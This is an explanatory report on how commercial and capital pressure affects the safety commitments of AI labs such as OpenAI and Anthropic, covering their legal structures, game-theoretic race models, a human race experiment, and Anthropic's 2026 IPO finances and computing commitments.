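# Commercial pressure on AI labs and the durability of their charter and acquisition commitments

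## What the labs promised and who can enforce it

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems promised, when their founders set them up or sold them, to put safety or the public good before profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made one of the most specific of these promises in its 2018 charter. It described its goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI said it was worried about a late race toward AGI that left no time for precautions.

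By 2026 OpenAI was competing with several rivals for capital and customers. In September it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors and competing for business customers with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). It raised $15 billion, half that amount, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. A week later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that, from a commercial point of view, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

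It would have cost OpenAI far less to stop competing in 2018 than in 2026, when it would have to abandon customers and tell investors who had just put in $15 billion that the company was going to help a rival. Similar promises at other companies would now be costly to keep too. Whether any rival has ever met the charter's condition is a separate and harder question.

### Why the labs need so much capital

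A frontier lab ("lab" for short) is a company that develops AI models at or near the limit of what anyone's models can do. These companies are called labs because they began in research, but they are now large businesses, and computing dominates their plans. They pay for computing both to train models and to serve them to customers. To train a model, a lab runs it over enormous amounts of text, code and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. This occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months before the lab earns anything from the model. To serve the model, the lab runs it each time a customer sends a request, so the bill grows with use.

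Chips, power and buildings take years to arrange, so labs sign contracts for them long before they know what their revenue will be. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases by the time it went public, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Few companies could meet such obligations without outside investors, and OpenAI cited the need to raise capital as a reason for its 2025 restructuring.

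### Whom the directors must serve

Investors expect something in return, and how far directors may disappoint them depends on the company's legal form.

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must serve its stated mission and may not pay out its surplus to insiders or investors, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. OpenAI's founders chose this form in 2015. Under their certificate of incorporation, reproduced in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) explained that the founders had believed a public charity was the most effective vehicle for the mission. By then, according to the law review article *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), OpenAI had come to believe that it could not achieve the public good without more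 private profit than tax exemption allows.

In 2019 OpenAI placed a "capped-profit" subsidiary under its nonprofit. Investors could take profits up to a ceiling, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above it. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, puts Microsoft's ceiling at 100 times its initial investment, so $1 billion could return at most $100 billion. "Capped profit" describes a contract with investors rather than a legal category. The nonprofit's directors stayed in control and still owed their duty to the mission.

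A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and since October 2025 so is OpenAI's business. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a PBC differs from an ordinary company. Directors of an ordinary company would have breached their duties by refusing so high an offer, even if they thought Musk the wrong owner, whereas directors of a PBC could have weighed other considerations. The PBC form gives directors more discretion than obligation because, as Ebrahim points out, the board decides how to weigh the interests. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that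 grades AI companies on safety, notes that Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission, but Delaware does not. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware.

A purpose trust holds property for a purpose, whereas an ordinary trust holds it for named people. Anthropic's purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the trust has the same purpose as the company, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees hold a single share, which they use to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Although the trustees serve only this purpose, the directors they elect must balance it against shareholders' interests, as all directors of a public benefit corporation must.

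Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) classifies Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation. The directors of an ordinary, wholly owned subsidiary answer to the parent company as its only shareholder, and the parent's directors answer to the parent's shareholders. DeepMind's mission statement also mentions benefiting humanity, but the company's legal form gives nobody a duty to put that first.

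### Four kinds of promise

A commitment here means a stated promise to act or not to act in a certain way, even when keeping it hurts the lab. Its legal strength depends mostly on whether it has an enforcer and who holds the amendment power. An enforcer is a person or body outside management with the legal power to make the lab keep the promise. The amendment power is the right to change or delete it. A promise that management can easily delete is weak even if it has a powerful enforcer.

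Some promises are contract terms in a sale. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling the lab to Google in 2014. When Microsoft bought a stake in OpenAI and rights to its technology in 2019, the agreement included a term known as the AGI clause, which excluded AGI from those rights. Normally only the parties can enforce such terms, and they can agree to change them without consulting the public, whom the terms may have been meant to protect. A seller who has been paid and now works for the buyer is in a weak position to sue. These promises take effect either when the deal closes or when an event named in the contract occurs, such as the arrival of AGI.

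Charter clauses are public statements of principle. American lawyers often call a company's certificate of incorporation its charter, but OpenAI's charter is a separate document with a different legal status. OpenAI wrote it, and in 2018 no outsider had a direct right to demand that it help a rival, although state attorneys general could in principle act against the directors of a charity who betrayed its mission. The 2025 agreement with two of those attorneys general requires OpenAI's business to adopt the charter as its principles. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by an advocacy group that had opposed the original plan, points out that the promise to stop and assist would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The trigger for that promise is also loose, because OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance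 of success within two years as a typical condition and left the rest to case-by-case agreements. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that in the principles it published in April 2026, OpenAI explicitly reserved the right to change course.

A lab's safety policy commits it to a given level of protection once tests show that a model has a given dangerous capability. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023. These policies began as voluntary documents that the lab writes, interprets and revises. A 2025 California law, SB 53, lets the state's attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, but the developer still writes the framework and can revise it.

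Legal structures, such as share classes, trusts, and agreements with state officials, are another kind of commitment. They have no single trigger, because the powers always exist and begin to matter when their holder uses them. They are also the only kind that routinely comes with an enforcer, so the dispute is over who can remove the enforcer. At Anthropic, a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, that this power makes the arrangement workable, since trustees who fear dismissal won't go too far. Anyone who wants the trust to hold out against investors will see the same provision as its weak point. Under the share structure that came with the stock market listing, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes.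 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's structure since October 2025 rests on the agreement already mentioned, in which the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appoints the company's directors. It is doubtful as an enforcer outside management because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical advocacy page. The attorneys general are outside management, and OpenAI would risk legal action if it dropped their terms on its own, though Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if the company went back and asked for changes.

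| Promise | Date | Kind | Enforcer | Amendment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's terms with Google | 2014 | Terms of a sale | At most the sellers; nobody on the public's behalf | Google and the sellers, by agreement |
| OpenAI's charter | 2018 | Charter clause | At first none directly; since 2025 the two attorneys general, through their agreement | OpenAI; since 2025 within the limits of that agreement |
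| AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI | 2019 | Terms of a sale (a stake and technology rights) | OpenAI's nonprofit board, against Microsoft | Microsoft and OpenAI, by agreement |
| Anthropic's RSP | 2023 | Safety policy | None at adoption | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | Legal structure | The trustees, through the directors they elect | A supermajority of investors can end it |
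| OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general | 2025 | Legal structure | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI and the attorneys general together |

### How to tell whether a promise held

Durability means that the promised conduct occurs once keeping the promise has become costly. A promise can end up in one of five ways:

- *Kept at a cost*: the lab did what it had promised, and lost money, time, customers or capital by it.
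- *Rewritten*: the lab openly changed the text, either before the promise would bind or at the moment it did.
- *Broken*: the text was still in force and the lab acted against it.
- *Lapsed*: the lab never carried the promise out, or quietly ended it.
- *Untested*: keeping the promise has not yet become costly.

How a commitment is labeled depends partly on whether the lab can amend it. A lab that can edit its own policy rarely needs to break it, because it can publish a new version first. A short list of broken promises is therefore weak evidence that a lab's commitments last, unless one has also checked which promises were rewritten.

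Anthropic's commitment to slow down for safety is untested, and accounts differ on whether it depends on what rivals do. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. As worded, this is a unilateral commitment, which binds a lab whatever its rivals do. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. That would be a conditional commitment, which binds only if rivals do likewise or lag behind. The two commitments would lead Anthropic to act differently only when slowing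 down alone is expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made the same point about Anthropic's whole structure when she told Boston 25 News that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly.

Keeping a promise can also be profitable. Business customers may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. If a lab is cautious in order to win them, it has kept its word, but that doesn't show whether it would stay cautious if doing so lost it customers.

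It is even harder to show why a lab weakened a promise, because a change made in the middle of a race may have other causes. In its tax form for 2022, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, which it filed in late 2025 as it was restructuring, OpenAI had dropped both "safely" and the words about financial return. Ebrahim, who noticed the change, believes it signals that profit now ranks above safety. Fried thinks the loss of "safely" matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. The replacement text, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 charter, which OpenAI wrote a year before Microsoft invested anything. The timing is therefore consistent with OpenAI cutting the old words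 to please investors, bringing the form into line with a much older text, or both.

According to Ebrahim, the terms of OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 turned the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit business. Because the investors put this demand in the contract, it is stronger evidence that capital influenced OpenAI's structure than timing alone. It still doesn't prove that OpenAI's directors would have kept the old structure if investors hadn't asked for a change.

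Lévesque compares labs with different legal forms and finds that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market". If she is right, the cause is probably something they have in common, and the need for capital is the obvious candidate. But she compares only three companies, which also differ in age, products and founders, and which constantly react to one another. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter could find only three businesses in any industry that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

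## What race and commitment theory predicts

Lévesque found that labs of different legal forms all move with the market. One possible explanation is that each lab fears a less careful rival will get ahead of it. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this fear mathematically as a race. The models are too simple to forecast what any particular company will do, but they are useful for checking whether an argument about promises is consistent and which facts it depends on.

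### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and they affect the outcome only if that team wins. The winner's AI is safe and profitable with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

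A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just under s − D. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, which is therefore what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the second team undercuts the leader whenever s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

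s = D/e,

or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with Δ for the lead.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. It can be twice as careful because the second team has less reason to take risks to win.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each extra team makes disaster more likely if teams know every team's capability, or if they know none, not even their own. If each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can make the race safer when capability counts for a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

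The paper's most surprising result is that giving teams more information about capabilities tends to raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own (private information) and 42% if each knows both (public information). Seeing a rival close behind gives the leader a reason to cut precautions that it would otherwise lack. However, public information can be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

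### Adding a promise

Nobody in *Racing to the Precipice* makes a promise. The arithmetic that follows adds one to the model and is not from the paper.

Suppose the leader in the same two-team race, with D = 0.2 and e = 1, has bound itself never to go below a safety level of 0.3. The second team can then win by choosing a level just under 0.1, and it does so because at e = 1 it gets nothing from the leader's success. The promise makes the leader lose the race and lowers the winner's safety level from 0.2 to about 0.1.

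A stricter promise works better. If the leader has committed to a safety level of at least 0.7, the second team can win with a level just under 0.5 and has no reason to go lower. The leader still loses, but the AI that gets built is much safer than it would have been without the promise. The break-even point is a promised minimum of 0.4. A minimum between 0.2 and 0.4 makes the AI less safe than no promise would, and a minimum of 0.2 or less changes nothing.

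A third team now joins, 0.1 behind the second. If the second team tried to win at a safety level of 0.5, the third could beat it at just under 0.4. The second and third teams are in the same kind of race as before, but with a lead of only 0.1, so the second team wins at 0.1.

| Leader's promise | Teams | Who wins | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two or three | The leader | 0.2 |
| Never below 0.3 | Two | The second team | Just under 0.1 |
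| Never below 0.7 | Two | The second team | Just under 0.5 |
| Never below 0.7 | Three | The second team | 0.1 |

These numbers help in assessing the usual argument against slowing down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) presents a version in which a company that pauses alone may sacrifice its position and years of progress without making anyone safer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a similar argument about pacing and China. Some people go further and claim that a lone pause lets the least careful developer set the pace.

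With two teams and a demanding promise, that claim is false in the model. With three teams it looks more plausible, but its explanation is slightly wrong, because all the teams in the model have the same motives and none is careless by nature. The result depends on how closely the third team follows the second. If the leader had been only 0.1 ahead and the second team 0.3 ahead of the third, the leader's promise of 0.7 would have raised the winner's safety from 0.1 to 0.3. So to know whether its pause would do harm, a lab has to compare its own lead with the lead the next lab would inherit. The case against pausing alone is strongest when a lab is far ahead and its rivals are close together.

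OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause differs in that it applies to a lab that has fallen behind. Suppose the second of the three teams drops out. The leader's nearest rival is now 0.3 behind rather than 0.2, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.3, and any help from the team that dropped out would widen the lead further. The second team also gives up nothing by keeping the promise, because it was going to lose the race anyway. The model is least like the AI industry here, because a real lab in second place has a business to lose.

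### Models in which rivals respond

Armstrong's teams choose once. Several newer models give rivals more room to respond, and they disagree about what one lab's restraint would achieve.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the industry shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The most hopeful result, as described in the University of Chicago's account of the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end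 up better off. The paper's abstract claims only that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the effect of one lab slowing down alone. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but adds to a shared risk of catastrophe. In the baseline, each lab spends 50% on this research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that binds all three to the best common share, which is close to zero, cuts the probability to 6%. If only one lab slows to that share, the other two reduce theirs to 35% and the probability falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

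Most of that fall comes from the lab's own slowdown. Each lab in the model contributes a third of the total hazard, so a lab that nearly stops removes most of its own third. By Gan's formula, the risk would fall to about 61% even if the other two labs didn't react (this figure is calculated here, not reported by Gan). In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a lab that drops back removes no danger of its own. Whether one lab's pause can help therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes only from the lab that wins the race or from every lab near the frontier.

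Gan's numbers are illustrative rather than estimates. He takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the intensity of the contest so that labs spend 50% on research. The predicted reaction of rivals is also sensitive to his assumptions. At his baseline, rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown by one lab, but they would speed up if the prize were smaller.

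He also finds that a promise about precautions reduces risk less than a promise about speed. If every lab raises the share of computing it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing harder, at 75% rather than 50%, and the risk falls only to about 54%.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while watching each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The paper compares racing at full speed with pacing, in which the leader is willing to wait for both safety and its rival to catch up. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone, and when the risk is high, pacing is the only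 one. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria.

One of their examples from this middle range shows why pausing alone is risky. A firm with a small lead slows down to the speed of safety progress. If its rival catches up and then slows down too, both are safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit instead of the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing. The loss is only about 1.5%, but in the model it is enough to make the leader race. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

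In that middle range, the firms can keep to a safe pace through a conditional commitment in which each holds to it as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks it. This works only if they can detect a breach in time. A firm that can hide its most advanced models inside the company can build up a lead before its rival notices, and if detection takes longer than a certain time, the firms can no longer sustain the safe pace.

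Fudenberg and Koh therefore want transparency about internal models, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability is usually dangerous. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of information depends on whether labs can respond to each other over time. In a single round, a lab can use the information to work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. Over repeated rounds, it can also use the information to catch a rival that breaks a commitment. The repeated case seems closer to the AI industry, where labs release models every few months, though they also keep their best models to themselves for a while.

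Two papers about countries dispute that racing is in a country's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that the race is a prisoner's dilemma (where each side does better by racing whatever the other does), partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, and treats the winner's advantage as variable. Countries have much less reason to race if coming second in a safe race is nearly as good as winning. The same would be true of labs, but a lab in second place can go bankrupt, which usually doesn't happen to a country.

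### How people behave in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online to play a similar race in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but winners who had played Unsafe risked losing everything. The risk rose with their share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

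Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict what they did. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that players copied each other. If two players were level and had both been playing Safe, one player's switch to Unsafe made the odds of the other choosing Unsafe in the next round about 1.8 times as high.

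The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. The main estimate is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers found it only after their planned tests had shown no significant effect. The experiment doesn't show what an AI executive would do with billions of dollars at stake, and its players couldn't make binding promises. Players also tended to switch to Safe when their opponent had played Safe, which suggests that one player's restraint can encourage the other's.

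In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to up to five players. The effect of adding competitors differed from model to model. Models could also recite the rules yet lose track of the game state or miscalculate the payoffs. This makes the simulations poor evidence about how companies respond to competition.

### What makes a promise credible

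The arithmetic with the floor of 0.7 assumed that the leader would keep its word. But once the second team has settled just under 0.5, the leader is about to lose, and it could win by going just below 0.7. Outsiders would have trouble even noticing so small a breach. Gan similarly concludes that a voluntary pledge by all labs to go slowly would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

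The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up their own freedom to act. An army that burns the bridge behind it can make a believable promise to stand and fight because it can no longer retreat, but this only works if the other side knows the bridge is gone. A lab that publishes a strict safety policy but keeps the power to amend it can still back out. The amendment power matters because a lab can be sincere when it makes a promise and still have strong reasons to rewrite it later.

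A party that cannot remove its option to break a promise may still be able to make the promise credible by offering a hostage. Oliver Williamson, in *Credible Commitments* (1983), used the word for anything valuable that a party to a deal will lose if it breaks its word. He wrote that a good hostage is worth more to the giver than to the holder, because otherwise the holder may be tempted to keep it. A lab could in principle put up money that it would forfeit if it released a model without the promised tests.

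At the moment, the labs' largest hostages commit them to continuing instead of stopping. A lab that signs contracts for years of computing power loses heavily if it slows down and its revenue stops growing. The contracts are a credible commitment to keep going, which makes any promise to stop less believable. *Who Can Say No?* describes this capital as a bet on speed.

Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) is about buyers who can't judge what they are getting. Someone who gives money for famine relief abroad rarely sees whether the food arrives. A business could quietly deliver less and pay the difference to its owners. Donors trust a nonprofit more because nobody is entitled to the difference. The public similarly can't see how carefully an AI lab has trained and tested a model for safety, so Hansmann's argument gives a good reason to trust a lab that can't pay out profits.

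Taking away the owners' profit removes one motive for breaking a promise, but it leaves the desire to win. In the race model, teams cut corners because they want to win, whether or not they would profit. A nonprofit whose staff are convinced that only they can be trusted with AGI has an enmity (e) close to 1, and it may race as hard as any business.

Trustworthy managers can be replaced by people who don't keep their promises. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that companies rely on many unwritten promises, for example that loyal workers will keep their jobs in bad years. Workers believe these promises because they trust the managers. A buyer who never made them can take over, break them and keep the savings, so part of the apparent efficiency gain is money taken from people who had relied on the old managers. Shleifer and Summers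 were writing about hostile bids, but the same thing can happen after a friendly sale or when new investors gradually gain control. If a lab's promise depends on its founders' character, it is only as durable as their control of the company.

### What the race models leave out

In the models, safety is mostly a cost, but it may not be one in reality. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that labs may have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or if they fear costly regulation, though it doubts that this motive outweighs competitive pressure. Staff also care about safety. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading labs in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

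Suppose that in the Armstrong model caution attracts better engineers, so that each team regains half the speed it loses by being careful. A lead of 0.2 then works like a lead of 0.4, and at e = 1 the leader can double its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If caution regained all the lost speed, safety would not conflict with winning, and no promise would be needed.

Labs can also coordinate, and they have a reason to. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates each team's expected payoff in the Armstrong model as the winner's expected safety multiplied by a constant. A team that doesn't yet know whether it will lead would therefore gain from any agreement that makes the race safer.

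Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), list five conditions that make such cooperation easier:

- *High trust*: each lab expects the others to cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: all of them gain a lot if everyone develops AI responsibly.
- *Low exposure*: a lab doesn't lose much if it cooperates and the others don't.
- *Low advantage*: a lab doesn't gain much by defecting while the others cooperate.
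- *Shared downside*: all of them lose a lot if nobody is responsible.

Today's labs probably meet the second and fifth conditions. The conditions on exposure and advantage are harder to meet, because a lab that falls behind may lose customers and capital to one that doesn't. A conditional commitment reduces exposure, since a lab can drop it when others defect, but it also gives every lab an excuse to drop it. Gan warns that coordinating on an industry-wide limit on research would also raise questions under competition law, even if the labs made no agreement about prices.

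The most important omission may be legal liability. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect two players' choice between racing and waiting, however large the catastrophe, because each would suffer from it no matter who caused it. Liability falls on the company that did the damage, so a lab that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even when its rivals aren't. This works best for accidents that a lab could survive and pay for, since a catastrophe might leave no company to sue and no working courts. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also suggests that penalties alone may not be enough. Its players bore the risk of their own Unsafe choices, and many still chose Unsafe when that risk could rise to 90%.

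## What financial filings show about the pressure

In the race models, a lab cuts its precautions because a rival is close behind. A rival can stay close only if it can pay for computing power, so rivals' budgets are a rough measure of the pressure. In 2026 OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing to about $750 billion through 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. By June Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave this as a reason Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. Google and Meta also have large businesses outside AI to fall back on, while substantially all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out.

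Anthropic is the first frontier lab to list its own shares, so its finances are the easiest to examine. Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement describing its business, its accounts and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so outsiders know much less about its finances.

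### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The quarterly figures below come from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* and UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, with gaps filled by subtracting one reported period from another.

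| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic made its first operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business, before the effects of financing) in the second quarter, then made an operating loss in the third. CNN Chile attributes the loss mainly to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program and $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic rented short-term, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. A lab that buys too little capacity in advance therefore pays much more for the extra capacity it needs later, which helps explain why labs sign such long contracts.

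The $104 billion net loss for the nine months is mostly an accounting effect. Some investors held convertible notes, which are loans they can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, these notes and similar instruments became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the $94 billion increase as a loss even though it didn't pay anyone that money. The underlying business is close to breaking even. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, calculated for Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) that about 4% more revenue would have eliminated the nine-month operating loss.

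Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Mowshowitz concludes from this that it has spent very little money.

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use rather than serving customers. Labs in Gan's race model use 50% of their computing to make models more capable, but the Anthropic figure is broader because it includes safety research and the staff's own use of Claude. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic said safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. That is close to the 5% that labs start with in Gan's model.

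### What the commitment totals count

Anthropic has contracts to buy or rent computing capacity for years ahead, and these commitments are far larger than anything in its accounts so far. Press totals differ widely, from $417 billion in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) to as much as $807 billion in MarketWatch. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the October filing left the total blank. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives an earlier figure of $518 billion, from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September.

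The totals differ mainly because they include different contracts. Tom's Hardware lists the contracts with their amounts, and different combinations of them add up to several of the totals.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues | Agreements for future computing and infrastructure; accounts differ on which |
| $475 billion | Mint | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda |
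| $518 billion | CNA | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD, at the amounts in the September draft |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | The $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| More than $750 billion | Mint | The $475 billion, plus Broadcom's chip leases and the capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All of the contracts in the row above, plus AMD |
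| $895.4 billion | CNN Chile | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, from 2 November |

The $475 billion includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic can cancel that deal on 90 days' notice once the contract's initial periods end in early 2027. The total also leaves out $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases that Anthropic can't cancel, so it is not a maximum or a minimum for what Anthropic will pay.

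The $417 billion figure is the hardest to pin down. Hoffman and colleagues describe it as leases. Yeni Şafak describes it as money Anthropic has agreed since late 2025 to pay for chips and servers, however its business performs. UA.News, relaying Fortune, says Anthropic had made the agreements by the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's figure of about $55 billion for minimum purchase commitments at that date, even though the $55 billion excludes equipment leases. Anthropic probably signed most of the agreements in 2026.

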